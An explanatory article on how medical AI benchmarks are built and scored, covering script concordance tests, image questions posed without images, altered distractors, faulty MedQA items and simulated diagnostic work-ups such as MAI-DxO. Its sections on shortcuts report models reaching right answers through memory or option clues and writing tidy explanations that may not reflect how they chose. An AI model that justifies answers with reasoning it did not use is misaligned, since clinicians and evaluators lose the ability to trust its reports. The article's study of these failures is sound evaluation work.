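These errors are better evidence that models follow a familiar pattern than most wrong answers on mARC-QA are. Lack of knowledge can't explain them, because the changed text supplies the answer and the models still give the one that fits the original version. But a handful of altered puzzles can't show how often this happens with ordinary patients. Few clinical cases have a single famous version that could have appeared thousands of times in a model's training data.

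### How far should a new finding move a diagnosis?

Most new findings change a diagnosis less than learning that a patient has no appendix. Doctors get test results and observations one at a time, and each typically makes a diagnosis a little more or less likely, or doesn't affect it. Medical schools have long used script concordance tests to assess how well students weigh such findings. Each question gives a short case, a working hypothesis and one new finding. The candidate rates how the finding affects the hypothesis, from −2 (much less likely) through 0 (no change) to +2 (much more likely).

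In the invented vignette, the hypothesis would be appendicitis. The answer is −2 if the new finding is that surgeons took out the man's appendix two years ago, and 0 if it is that he had hay fever as a child. Many findings fall between these, and experts disagree about them, so no single answer is right. A panel of experts takes the test first, and its answers become the key. The panel in *Pain Management in Older Adults*, for example, was 13 geriatricians who had not helped write the questions.

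Candidates earn between 0 and 1 point for each question, depending on how many experts gave the same answer. The usual method divides that number by the number who chose the most popular answer. Suppose the new finding is a normal white blood cell count, which makes appendicitis somewhat less likely, and ten experts answer as follows:

| Answer | Experts who chose it | Points |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 1 | 1/6 ≈ 0.17 |
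| −1 | 6 | 6/6 = 1 |
| 0 | 3 | 3/6 = 0.5 |
| +1 | 0 | 0 |
| +2 | 0 | 0 |

A candidate who answers −2 has the right direction but gets only 0.17 points for overreacting. Answering 0 earns more.

Liam McCoy, a neurology resident at the University of Alberta, and colleagues gave 750 such questions to ten models and published the results in *NEJM AI* in 2025. The questions came from ten sets used in different countries and specialties. According to *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, an earlier version of the study, nine of those sets had never been public, so the models are less likely to have memorised them than MedQA. PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?* gives these scores from the published version:

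| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| o3 | 67.8% |
| GPT-4o | 63.9% |
| o1-preview | 58.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 55.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | 52.1% |

The comparison group was far larger than for mARC-QA, with 1,070 medical students, 193 residents (doctors in specialist training) and 300 specialists. Models matched or outperformed the students on several of the exams, but they did not reach the level of senior residents or specialists.

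These scores are far below the 90% or more that such models get on MedQA, but the two scales are not comparable, because experts disagree with one another and so don't get full marks either. In *The script concordance test in radiation oncology*, Lambert, Gagnon and colleagues (2009) gave a test of this kind to 155 people. The specialists averaged 77 out of 100, the residents 71 and the students 52. McCoy's team used different questions, so o3's 67.8% can't be placed exactly on that scale. But a perfect score is clearly the wrong standard, and it is more informative that the models did worse than doctors on the same questions.

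### Treating every detail as important

The models chose −2 and +2 too often, and Pittman, in *Teaching AI to Think Like a Clinician*, quotes the study's finding that reasoning models underused "the 0 response". In about 30% of the questions, the new finding was irrelevant. McCoy's team found that models treated such findings as significant about 90% of the time, whereas the clinicians recognised and ignored them (The Gateway, *Medical AI lacks clinical reasoning, U of A researcher finds*).

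Irrelevant findings could explain much of the models' shortfall. A model that got full marks on 70% of the questions, but earned points on only a tenth of the 30% with irrelevant findings, would score 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.10 = 73%. The real effect was probably smaller, because a wrong answer can still earn partial credit if some experts chose it.

Part of the overreaction may come from how models use the scale. A model and a doctor might agree that a finding raises the chance of appendicitis from 50% to 70%, but one might call that +1 and the other +2. The model would then be marked wrong against the panel's key over a difference in wording. This can't easily explain the trouble with irrelevant findings, because "no change" is much less open to interpretation.

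Another limitation of the key is that it rewards agreement with doctors. If the experts on a panel all overrate a sign, a model that weighs it correctly will score lower than doctors who share the mistake. Comparing the model's answers with data on how often a finding occurs in patients with and without the disease would avoid this problem, where such data exist.

Some teachers have tried using models as the panel to save experts' time. *Teaching Clinical Reasoning in Health Care Professions Learners* describes a trial with 25 medical students in which GPT-4o wrote the questions and six language models produced the scoring keys. If models overrate irrelevant findings, students scored with such keys could earn marks for doing the same.

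A model that changes its diagnosis because of childhood hay fever gives too much weight to a trivial fact, whereas a model that makes the mARC-QA error of ordering a scan for the patient with no brain gives too little weight to a decisive one. Training on exam questions may contribute to both errors. A typical exam vignette describes a recognisable disease in carefully chosen details, so a model trained on many of them could learn to favour the textbook diagnosis and to treat every detail as relevant. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

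If it is correct, a better score on one test may not mean a better score on the other, and could even come with a worse one. A model that examines every detail for a hidden catch will find more of the traps in mARC-QA, but it may also find significance where there is none. The rankings of the older models fit this loosely. DeepSeek-R1 had the highest score in the first mARC-QA study, but on script concordance it scored 8 points lower than GPT-4o, which was not among the top four on mARC-QA. The University of Alberta's *Doctors still outperform AI in clinical reasoning, study shows* (2025) also states that some changes meant to improve reasoning had made overconfidence worse. However, o3 is a reasoning model and had the highest score of all, so reasoning is not harmful in every case.

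There appear to be no published results on either test for models released in 2026. The newest model in the mARC-QA studies is GPT-5.1, from November 2025, and the script concordance scores come from models available in the first half of that year. McCoy and colleagues at Harvard and Stanford are building a larger set of medical tests, the ARISE Network's *Medical AI Superintelligence Test (MAST) Leaderboard*, which is to include script concordance questions. In May 2026 its public page listed that part as "coming soon".

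## Are right answers reached for the right reasons?

Models do not always reach right answers for the right reasons. In 2025, several leading models answered more than a third of a set of picture questions correctly without seeing the pictures. Clinicians had selected these questions because answering them requires the picture, and random guessing would have got a fifth of them right. The models evidently had another way to reach some of the answers, but it is harder to tell what it was and whether they also rely on it when they can see the picture.

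In the invented vignette, a model could choose "appendicitis" without weighing the man's symptoms. It might remember the answer from seeing the question during training. It might go by the options alone, since appendicitis is common in young men and often tested in exams. Or it might match the symptoms to a familiar pattern and ignore everything else. Any of these would earn full marks, but a new patient comes with no remembered answer or list of options, and may not fit the familiar pattern.

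### Picture questions without the pictures

The 2025 result comes from a series of stress tests on questions with medical images from the journals *JAMA* and the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM). The researchers first removed the images and left the text unchanged. Each cell in the table gives a model's accuracy with the image and then without it.

| Model | *JAMA*, 1,141 questions | NEJM, 743 questions | 175 NEJM questions that need the image |
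|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86.6% to 82.9% | 80.9% to 67.6% | 66.3% to 37.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.8% to 74.9% | 80.0% to 65.0% | 67.4% to 37.1% |
| o3 | 84.8% to 82.7% | 80.9% to 67.0% | 61.7% to 37.7% |
| o4-mini | 80.5% to 78.4% | 75.9% to 66.5% | 58.9% to 33.7% |
| GPT-4o | 69.9% to 68.9% | 66.9% to 37.3% | 46.3% to 3.4% |

Clinicians who reviewed the benchmarks judged that most of the *JAMA* questions can be answered from the text alone. A model that interprets text well should therefore be able to answer them without the image, so the *JAMA* figures are not evidence of shortcuts.

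The last column is more informative. GPT-5 got 66 of the 175 questions right without images. Guessing among five options would get about 35 right, and chance would rarely change that by more than about ten. GPT-4o had the lowest score, 3.4%, because it usually gave the most sensible reply, which was to refuse and explain that it could not see an image.

A right answer without the image could rest on legitimate clues in the text, such as the patient's age or symptoms, but some questions have no such clues. One asks only "What is the diagnosis?" and lists carcinoid syndrome, dermatomyositis, endocarditis, lichen planus and porphyria. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini all correctly chose dermatomyositis without the picture, and chose it again after the researchers shuffled the options. They may have memorized the question or picked the disease that appears most often in picture quizzes.

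### New distractors and new pictures

To find out what the models were using to choose answers, the researchers changed the options on the same 175 questions. They shuffled the order in one version and replaced one to four of the wrong options in others, always keeping the right answer.

| Model | No image, original options | No image, shuffled | No image, four new distractors | With image, original options | With image, four new distractors |
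|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 37.7% | 32.0% | 20.0% | 66.3% | 90.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 33.1% | 17.1% | 67.4% | 92.6% |
| o3 | 37.7% | 31.4% | 20.0% | 61.7% | 89.1% |
| o4-mini | 33.7% | 33.7% | 17.1% | 58.9% | 85.1% |
| GPT-4o | 3.4% | 0.6% | 2.3% | 46.3% | 84.0% |

The researchers interpret the drop in scores after shuffling the answers as a sign that models rely partly on an answer's position. The evidence for this is thin, because GPT-5 got only ten fewer questions right after the shuffle without the images, and eight more right with them.

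Replacing the distractors had a much clearer effect. With four new ones, the models that had beaten chance without images did only about as well as blind guessing, although the question and the right answer were the same. Their earlier success must have depended on the original distractors. Either the models recognised the question by its list of options, or the original distractors made the right answer stand out. Clues about the patient are a less likely explanation, because they would still have pointed to the right answer unless the new distractors fit them equally well.

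When the models were given the images, the new distractors made the questions much easier, and accuracy rose to around 90%. So the models did get useful information from the images.

Another version replaced one distractor with "unknown", which was the honest choice without the image. Yet GPT-5 picked the original right answer more often than before (42.9%, up from 37.7%). The increase may reflect the smaller number of options, because a model that never picks "unknown" is choosing among four instead of five, which by itself raises the success rate of blind guessing from 20% to 25%.

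These tests show that a shortcut was available, but not whether models take it when the image is present. To test that, the researchers swapped the image for one that showed a disease listed among the wrong answers. A model that relies on the picture should change its answer to match. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 80.8% to 47.5%, o3's from 76.7% to 52.5% and o4-mini's from 71.7% to 37.5%. GPT-4o's rose from 36.7% to 41.7%. The researchers conclude that the models had learned to associate the original pictures with their answers.

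The paper's examples only partly fit that conclusion. When a picture of porphyria replaced one of dermatomyositis, four of the five models still answered "dermatomyositis", as one would expect if they were repeating a learned answer. But when a picture of a brain aneurysm replaced the original in a question about Chiari malformation, a defect at the base of the skull, all five answered "Paget disease", neither the old answer nor the new one. Either they misread the picture or it was a poor one. The replacements came from a web image search, though someone checked each by hand. Accuracy alone can't distinguish repeating the original answer from failing to identify the new picture, but counting how often the models gave the original answer would.

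Text can also pull a model away from the correct reading of an image it can read. Buckley (2023), in *Multimodal Foundation Models Exploit Text to Make Medical Image Predictions*, tested GPT-4, Gemini Pro 1.0 and two open models on 1,014 cases. More informative text improved the models' performance but not people's reading of the images. Even a mild hint at a wrong diagnosis made the models miss cases they had got right from the image alone. These models are now old. A good score on text is also a poor guide to how well a model reads images. In *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models*, ten models answered 88.4% of written questions about low back pain correctly but did poorly on scans without text.

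### Irrelevant details and ordinary clinical writing

Exam vignettes contain little that doesn't matter, while real conversations and notes are full of it. At Amazon, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the limitations of medical reasoning in large language models*, made 512 MedQA cases look more like clinical text. They removed the answer options, so the model had to name the diagnosis itself, and altered each case in one of three ways:

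- They scattered ten medically irrelevant sentences through it.
- They replaced words with common abbreviations, such as "pt" for patient and "dx" for diagnosis.
- They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite it in a less formal style with the same facts.

None of these changes should affect the diagnosis. One clinician checked the irrelevant sentences and another checked the rewritten cases, each in a sample of 51. Neither found any problems.

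The irrelevant sentences lowered accuracy the most, by up to 9.4 percentage points among the nine open models. The largest models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, lost little accuracy. Abbreviations and rewriting barely affected DeepSeek-R1 and several other models, which is some evidence that those models were not just recalling the exact wording of MedQA.

Longer text might make a case harder whatever it says, so Cai and colleagues ran further versions on two of the weaker models.

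| Added to the case | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 8x7B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 38.9% | 40.5% |
| One irrelevant sentence | 35.4% | 38.8% |
| Five irrelevant sentences | 29.2% | 35.7% |
| Ten, scattered | 29.5% | 34.9% |
| Ten, in one block | 32.9% | 36.9% |
| Blank space of the same length | 39.0% | 39.9% |

Blank space did almost no harm, so the problem was the sentences' content rather than their length. The trivial sentences did less harm grouped in one block than scattered among the symptoms, perhaps because a block is easier to ignore.

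The drops are modest compared with the script concordance results, in which models treated about 90% of irrelevant findings as significant. The results are compatible because a model can give an irrelevant finding too much weight and still reach the right diagnosis. Scoring only the final diagnosis hides most such mistakes. The study also included none of the leading commercial models.

Cai and colleagues inserted their sentences at random. Pan, Jian and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine*, instead used a program that searches for changes that make a particular model fail, and found that performance on MedQA fell sharply. This kind of search is good at finding weaknesses, but its failure rates do not estimate how often a model would go wrong with ordinary patients.

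### Faulty questions and hard ones

Some errors on MedQA result from flawed questions. Liu, Liu and Wright (2026), in *Benchmark Integrity and Reasoning-Trace Errors in Medical Question Answering*, gave OpenAI's o1 all 1,273 test questions and traced the 63 it got wrong to their source websites. Fourteen had lost a figure needed to answer them. Another 12 were ambiguous, and the websites had since corrected them. In one, the candidate must identify the abnormality associated with the cause of a baby's heart murmur and trouble breathing while feeding. The corrected version adds that the baby's muscles go into spasm during a blood pressure reading, which points to a missing piece of chromosome 22, the answer already marked correct in MedQA.

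So 26 of the 63 errors, or 41%, involved faulty questions. The audit covered only wrong answers, so this doesn't show that o1 was better than its 95% score suggests. Some of the 1,210 questions that o1 got right probably have faults too, and a right answer to a question missing an essential figure would be a clear sign of guesswork or memory.

Neither o1 nor o3-mini flagged a fault in any of the 26 questions. GPT-5.2 pro, released in December 2025, flagged five missing figures and one ambiguity. Newer models may be getting better at detecting such faults, but GPT-5.2 pro still missed those in the other 20 questions.

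*Can LLMs Reason Like Doctors?* (Merenda, Gómez-Pérez and Rigau, 2026) is the broadest comparison, covering 77 models. Most of its questions came from a collection of hard items that fewer than half the systems in an earlier study had answered correctly. The models had to reply with the full text of an answer rather than just its letter, because models are known to favour certain option letters. The table shows some results for hard questions from three benchmarks.

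| Model | MedQA | PubMedQA | MetaMedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 23.0% | 30.0% | 18.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 16.3% | 14.0% | 11.0% |
| GPT-4o | 45% | 18% | 32% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 53% | 17% | 40% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 54% | 19% | 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59% | 16% | 52% |
| o3 | 78% | 23% | 64% |

Many of the smaller models did worse than random choice. Ignorance alone would not explain this, because a model that knew nothing would score at chance. Tempting wrong answers could explain it, and a set of questions that earlier systems failed is bound to contain many of them. Models may also have lost points for giving the right answer in words that the marking program did not accept. Scores below chance are therefore weak evidence of pattern matching. The gaps between models are more informative because all the models were tested in the same format.

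Merenda and colleagues also sorted 150 of the questions by the type of reasoning they require. The models did worst on induction, which means drawing a general conclusion from particular observations. But all 50 induction questions came from PubMedQA, where even o3 scored below chance on the hard items and some of the labels are debatable, so the low scores may be due more to PubMedQA than to induction.

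### The reasoning that a model writes down

Liu, Liu and Wright note that nothing guarantees that the steps in a model's written explanation are the ones that produced its answer. A model trained on thousands of worked medical answers can write a sound argument for an answer it reached some other way, just as a student who has seen the answer key can.

A review of the models' explanations in the image tests found right answers supported by features that were not in the picture. When a model misread an image, its later steps usually built on the mistake instead of correcting it. Asking for step-by-step reasoning also lowered accuracy on the NEJM questions for every model except o4-mini. Writing out the steps evidently changed some answers, but that doesn't mean the steps accurately describe why the model chose an answer.

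Liu, Liu and Wright classified the 37 errors that o1 made on sound questions, based on its written reasoning. Eleven came from misjudging which findings matter. In one, o1 focused on a man's exposure to asbestos and neglected his weight loss, anaemia and decades of heavy smoking, which pointed to lung cancer. Eleven errors concerned treatment, nine concerned diagnosis, and six concerned ethics or statistics. Only one error was a clear case of settling on an answer too early. These labels describe faults in the written reasoning, which may not match what went wrong inside the model.

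Sometimes a model's explanation does reveal a shortcut. The answer to one question depended on a patient's lack of a certain antibody. OpenAI's o3-mini wrote that none of the options mentioned this deficiency, then chose the only one that referred to antibodies. The patient's underlying illness can cause vitamin E deficiency, and the right answer was a complication of that deficiency. An explanation like this is better evidence of how a model chose its answer than a tidy one, because a model is unlikely to produce such a weak argument unless it contributed to the choice.

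A stronger test is to insert a mistake halfway through the model's written reasoning and let the model continue. If the final answer never changes, the written steps probably did not affect it.

Liu, Liu and Wright intervened at a deeper level, using a sparse autoencoder. This separate program breaks down a model's hidden states into many features, only a few of which are active at any moment, so that each may stand for one recognisable idea. Researchers can then strengthen a chosen feature while the model works and see whether its answers change.

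They did this in a small version of DeepSeek-R1, using features that were active around words typical of reasoning. Accuracy rose from 56.8% to 59.7% on MedQA and from 70.8% to 73.9% on PubMedQA. Doubling the strength made the reasoning much longer but no more accurate. The experiment shows that these features affect the answers but, as the researchers point out, not that any one of them corrects a particular kind of error.

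### Which tests can tell a shortcut from good judgment?

Doctors use shortcuts as well. An experienced dermatologist may recognise a rash at a glance and find the reasons afterwards, and nobody would call that a fault if the diagnosis rests on the rash. The trouble starts when an answer rests on something that will be absent or misleading in a clinic, such as the wording of a distractor. Different tests can expose different sources of a right answer:

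| Source of the right answer | Test | Result to expect |
|---|---|---|
| Memory of the question | Use cases written after the model's training ended | Accuracy falls |
| Clues in the options | Replace the distractors or remove the list | Accuracy falls |
| Legitimate clues in the text | Give doctors the same text without the image | Doctors also beat chance |
| A familiar link that skips other evidence | Change a decisive fact | The answer stays the same |
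| The evidence in the case | Change a decisive fact | The answer changes to fit |

Each test needs doctors' results for comparison. Removing the list of options makes a question harder for everyone, so a model's drop in accuracy is suspicious only if it is larger than the drop for doctors. The image tests compared the models only with blind guessing, so they don't show how well a doctor would have done from the text alone.

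Memorisation is the hardest source to rule out, because companies rarely disclose their training data. Merenda and colleagues gave models the start of a question and checked whether they could reproduce the rest almost word for word. A match is strong evidence that the model has seen the question, but a model that can't reproduce the wording may still remember the answer. *Evaluating foundation models on official German medical licensing examinations* compared the dates of successive exams with the dates when the models' training data reportedly ended. Two checks of this kind found no sign of substantial memorisation, although they could not exclude reworded copies. Access to those exams is restricted, so the result is weak evidence that models have not memorised a public benchmark like MedQA.

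The most direct test of whether a model uses the evidence is to change a decisive fact, provided there is a control. The control for the version of the invented vignette in which the man has had his appendix removed could be one in which he has had his tonsils removed. A model that uses the evidence should change its answer only in the appendix version, while one that reacts to any mention of surgery will change it in both.

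## How do models do when they must work up a case step by step?

The best systems of 2026 diagnose simulated patients correctly more often than generalist doctors do, even when they have to ask for nearly every fact. In October, Microsoft reported that its system got 83% of very hard cases right, compared with 36% for the doctors. Yet in April, a study of 21 models reported failure rates above 80% at listing the diseases a patient might have. The two results conflict less than they seem, mainly because the researchers scored different tasks by different rules.

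### From an exam question to a work-up

The invented vignette gives the young man's whole story in a few lines. A doctor in an emergency department may start with only a man's complaint that his stomach hurts. The doctor has to ask where the pain began and whether it has moved, choose which tests to order, and decide when the evidence is strong enough to stop investigating. During this process, called a work-up, the doctor keeps a differential diagnosis, a list of the conditions that could explain the findings so far.

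Poor self-monitoring and inflexible reasoning can do more harm in a work-up than in an exam. If a patient's appendix has been removed, an exam question will mention it, but in a work-up the model may have to request the surgical history. A model that has already diagnosed appendicitis has little reason to request it. An overconfident model will stop gathering information too early, and an underconfident one will keep ordering tests. A model that gives irrelevant findings too much weight, as many did on script concordance tests, may order tests for the wrong disease.

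*AgentClinic*, a benchmark of simulated consultations, makes MedQA cases harder by turning them into conversations. The model plays the doctor and has 20 exchanges to question a patient and request measurements, with GPT-4 supplying the responses. Claude 3.5 Sonnet diagnosed 62.1% of the cases correctly, GPT-4 51.6%, GPT-4o 34.2% and Llama 2 70B 4.5%. Three doctors averaged 54%, but their scores varied so widely that the average means little. GPT-4o answered 85.3% of the original questions correctly in the test by Bedi and colleagues. Some of the difference must come from removing the answer options, so it doesn't isolate the effect of having to ask questions.

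### Abdominal pain in hospital records

*Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models* (Hager, Jungmann and colleagues, 2024) describes an influential early test that used the records of 2,400 real patients with abdominal pain. Each patient had one of four common conditions: inflammation of the appendix, the gallbladder, the pancreas or small pouches in the colon. The model started with the patient's history and had to request examination findings, blood tests and scans before giving a diagnosis and a treatment plan.

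The models diagnosed patients less accurately than doctors did. They often departed from guidelines on tests and treatment, and they had trouble interpreting laboratory results. Their diagnoses also changed with the order in which they received the information. They may have fixed on an early finding and neglected later ones, but models can also give text more or less weight because of its position, regardless of its medical content.

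These findings are weak evidence about current systems because Hager and colleagues tested open models built on Meta's Llama 2, which dates from 2023 and did badly in AgentClinic. Their method is less dated than their results, and later researchers have also used hospital records to make models gather information for themselves.

### Twenty-nine cases in stages

In April 2026, Rao, Esmail and colleagues published a much broader comparison, *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*. They tested 21 models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 29 teaching cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. Each case has questions on the differential diagnosis, choice of tests, final diagnosis and treatment, plus some miscellaneous ones. The model must select every option that applies.

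This is only partly a work-up because the information arrives in stages but the model doesn't choose it. The model receives the next batch whatever it answered, so even after a poor differential it still gets the test result that reveals the diagnosis.

*AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*, Mass General Brigham's press release for the study, reports that every model got the final diagnosis right more than 90% of the time once it had all the information, but failed on the differential diagnosis more than 80% of the time. The paper reports only that failure rates were "often" above 80%. Rao and colleagues conclude that doctors keep several possibilities open while models settle on a single answer too soon.

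### How much of the gap comes from the marking?

A model failed a question unless it selected every correct option and no incorrect one. This rule is very hard on long lists. Suppose a question lists ten diseases, and a model judges correctly whether each belongs in the differential 85% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance of getting the whole list right is:

0.85¹⁰ ≈ 0.20

The model fails 80% of these questions, even though 85% of its individual judgments are right. The final diagnosis is easier to get right, because a model that recognises the one correct disease can reject all the others.

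The paper's accuracy figures appear to include partial credit, and by that measure the models scored about 21 percentage points higher on final diagnoses than on differentials. With all-or-nothing marking, the gap was often more than 70 points. By this rough comparison, the stricter marking seems to account for over two thirds of the larger gap.

The remaining 21 points could reflect a weakness in the models or a harder task. Doctors' scores would help distinguish the two, but no doctors took the test. A careful doctor might also leave out one rare disease or include one that the answer key omits.

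The failure rate is also weak evidence that models settle on one answer too soon, because a model can fail by selecting too few diseases or too many. A model that selects only appendicitis fails, and so does one that selects every correct disease but adds a kidney stone. Counting how many options each model selected would show which error was more common.

Rao and colleagues also turned off optional reasoning settings to compare the basic models, so their results may understate what the newer models can do.

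### A score made from a polygon

Rao and colleagues introduced the PrIME-LLM score to summarise a model's performance over a whole case. They draw a chart with five spokes, one for each type of question, and mark the model's accuracy on each spoke. The score is the area of the polygon formed by joining the marks, divided by the area for a perfect model.

The polygon consists of five triangles, and the area of each is proportional to the product of two neighbouring accuracies. If the accuracies are a₁ to a₅, in order around the chart, the score is the average of those products:

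PrIME-LLM = (a₁a₂ + a₂a₃ + a₃a₄ + a₄a₅ + a₅a₁) / 5

The researchers chose this score to reward balanced performance, but it does so unreliably. These three invented models have the same average accuracy:

| Accuracies in order around the chart | Average | PrIME-LLM |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1, 1 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1, 1 | 0.80 | 0.65 |

The last model is much less balanced than the first but scores slightly higher, because its two weak areas are next to each other.

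The 21 models had PrIME-LLM scores from 0.64 to 0.78 and ordinary accuracy from 0.81 to 0.90. PrIME-LLM adds little to accuracy, because the models rank almost identically on both measures (rank correlation 0.98). Rao and colleagues take the wider spread of PrIME-LLM scores as a sign of important differences that accuracy doesn't show, but multiplying accuracies together widens the spread anyway (0.81² ≈ 0.66 and 0.90² = 0.81). The separate figures for each type of question are more useful.

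### A looser rule for the differential

A study published in *Science* a few weeks after Rao's used a more lenient test. It checked whether OpenAI's o1 included the correct diagnosis in its list of possible diagnoses for 143 difficult NEJM cases. The epocrates article *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026) reports that o1 outperformed physicians across a range of diagnostic tasks.

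Those tasks included real emergency cases, in which doctors have little information to go on. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reports that the model's diagnosis was right or close in 67% of cases, compared with 55% for the physicians. This is evidence that models are of some use at the uncertain start of a case. However, a lenient scoring rule has its own flaw, because a long list of diagnoses is more likely to include the right one by luck.

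### A patient who answers only what the doctor asks

The Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO) comes closer to a real work-up. The final study appeared in *Science* in October 2026. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version, describes the method.

The team turned 304 NEJM cases into simulated consultations. Each begins with two or three sentences about the patient, such as a 29-year-old woman with a sore throat and swelling and bleeding around a tonsil, which antimicrobial drugs have not relieved. The solver can then ask questions, order specific tests or end the case by committing to a final diagnosis.

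A separate model, the Gatekeeper, has the full case file and plays the part of the patient and the laboratory. It gives a finding only if the solver asks for it, and it doesn't interpret results. It refuses vague requests such as "blood work", so the solver must order a particular scan or blood test.

Solvers often ask for information that the published case doesn't include. At first the Gatekeeper replied that it was not available, but solvers could infer from this that they were pursuing the wrong line of inquiry. So the researchers had the Gatekeeper invent results that fit the rest of the case, without saying that they were invented. Doctors reviewed 508 of the Gatekeeper's replies, some with real results and some with invented ones, and agreed that none gave away the diagnosis.

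The simulation is easier than a hospital in some ways. The Gatekeeper answers in clear clinical language, whereas real people may forget or misunderstand. The results it invents are also designed to fit the case, while real tests sometimes point to a disease the patient doesn't have.

Another model marks the final diagnosis from 1 to 5. A score of 4 or 5 counts as correct, meaning that any mistake would leave the treatment largely unchanged. Doctors who marked a sample of 112 diagnoses disagreed with the model on five, and in four of those they thought it was too strict.

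### Five doctors played by one model

MAI-DxO is scaffolding, meaning software that organises how a model works without changing the model itself. It has one model play five doctors who discuss the case:

- Dr. Hypothesis keeps a list of the three likeliest diagnoses and updates their probabilities after each finding.
- Dr. Test-Chooser picks up to three tests per round that would best distinguish between those diagnoses.
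- Dr. Challenger looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis and suggests tests that could disprove it.
- Dr. Stewardship objects to expensive tests that would add little, and looks for cheaper ones.
- Dr. Checklist checks that the test names are valid and the reasoning is consistent.

After each discussion, the panel asks questions, orders tests or gives a diagnosis. It gives a diagnosis only when its certainty passes a threshold, so when it stops depends on the model's estimate of its own confidence. Dr. Challenger's role directly addresses inflexible reasoning.

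In one case, a man in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer. Working alone, OpenAI's o3 suspected that an antibiotic had poisoned him, ordered a brain scan and other tests, and got the diagnosis wrong at an estimated cost of $3,431. When the panel used the same model, Dr. Hypothesis suggested in the first round that he might have been poisoned by something in the hospital. The panel asked about hand sanitizer, the man admitted drinking it, and a blood test confirmed the diagnosis, for a total cost of $795.

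A Chinese feature article, 字母榜's *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), retells a similar case from the *Science* paper. A patient had weak legs, repeated falls, bruises, bleeding gums and missing teeth. GPT-5 alone focused on nerve disease and never found the cause. The panel connected the bleeding gums with the patient's stomach surgery and lack of fruit, ordered a vitamin C test, and diagnosed scurvy.

Such cases show how a panel can help, but the researchers picked them because the panel did well. These examples don't show how often the extra discussion makes a model switch from a right answer to a wrong one.

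### What the doctors could use

Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced the main results:

| Simulated cases | MAI-DxO | Doctors with reference materials |
|---|---|---|
| Very hard NEJM cases | 83% | 36% |
| More typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% |

The doctors were generalists, and they scored higher on the NEJM cases when they could look things up. The Korean journalist 박 (2026), in *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, reports that they got 22% right without references and 36% with textbooks and web searches. In the 2025 version, 21 doctors from the United States and Britain scored 19.9%. Nori and colleagues banned search engines to stop those doctors from finding the published cases, and also banned language models.

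A generalist who suspected a rare cancer would normally refer the patient to a specialist, and could ask colleagues about other cases, so even 36% is not what a hospital would achieve with such patients. The study compares individual generalists with one system that draws on all of medicine. That may still be the right comparison for a patient in a remote clinic with no specialist nearby.

The emergency cases, drawn from the emergency department records in MIMIC-IV-ED, are a fairer test of generalists. The doctors' 47% still seems low for fairly ordinary cases. The simulation may be part of the reason, if the doctors had to type their questions and could not see or examine anyone, as in the 2025 version. The system's lead over doctors could therefore be smaller than 33 points in a real emergency department.

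The 83% also doesn't show whether MAI-DxO recognised the other 17% as doubtful.

### Why the results point in opposite directions

The three main studies differ in almost every respect that could affect a score:

| | Hager and colleagues | Rao and colleagues | MAI-DxO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Open models built on Llama 2 | 21 models from 2024 and 2025, with optional reasoning off | Leading models up to GPT-5.5 |
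| Scaffolding | Software for requesting information | None | A panel of five roles |
| Who chose the tests | The model | The case | The system |
| What counted as right | The patient's actual condition | Every correct option and no incorrect one | A diagnosis close enough to leave treatment largely unchanged |
| Cases | Hospital records, four conditions | Teaching cases | Hard NEJM cases and emergency records |

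Newer models probably explain most of the improvement since Hager's study. On the NEJM cases, given the same short instructions and no panel, GPT-4o got 49.3% right and o3 got 78.6%. IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, says the *Science* study also attributes much of the gain to better underlying models, with GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 performing best.

The panel helped weaker models more than strong ones. It raised accuracy by an average of 11 percentage points across the models in the 2025 version, but raised o3's only from 78.6% to 81.9%, a difference that could be due to chance. The clearer benefit for o3 was a drop in the cost of tests from $7,850 to $4,735 per case. Running several panels and combining their answers raised its accuracy to 85.5%, but also raised the cost to $7,184.

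The difference in scoring explains the contrast with Rao's study better than the models or the panel do. GPT-5 was among the best models in both studies, and o3 did well on the NEJM cases without a panel. But Microsoft scored only the final diagnosis, which Rao's models got right more than 90% of the time. MAI-DxO might still fail Rao's strict test of the differential diagnosis.

The system's success suggests that its differentials are good enough to be useful. A system that never considers scurvy is unlikely to order a vitamin C test, and the Gatekeeper gives the result only if asked. Success on these cases is better evidence about the early stages of a diagnosis than a checklist is, because a serious omission can lead the solver to the wrong diagnosis.

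The doctors scored 11 points higher on the emergency cases than on the NEJM cases, while the system scored three points lower. The NEJM cases involve rare diseases, which favour a system trained on text about all of them, so they exaggerate the advantage a system would have with everyday patients.

Memorisation could also have helped on the NEJM cases, which were published between 2017 and 2025. Nori and colleagues set aside the 56 newest cases during development, and the system did about as well on them as on the rest. Most of the 56 were published after the training cutoffs of the models in the 2025 version. The check is less reassuring for GPT-5.5, a newer model whose training data could include these cases.

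None of the 304 NEJM patients was healthy or had a harmless complaint, so the benchmark could not measure false alarms. A solver was never wrong to look for a serious disease. In an ordinary clinic, where many patients need only reassurance, always looking for one would lead to unnecessary scans and biopsies.

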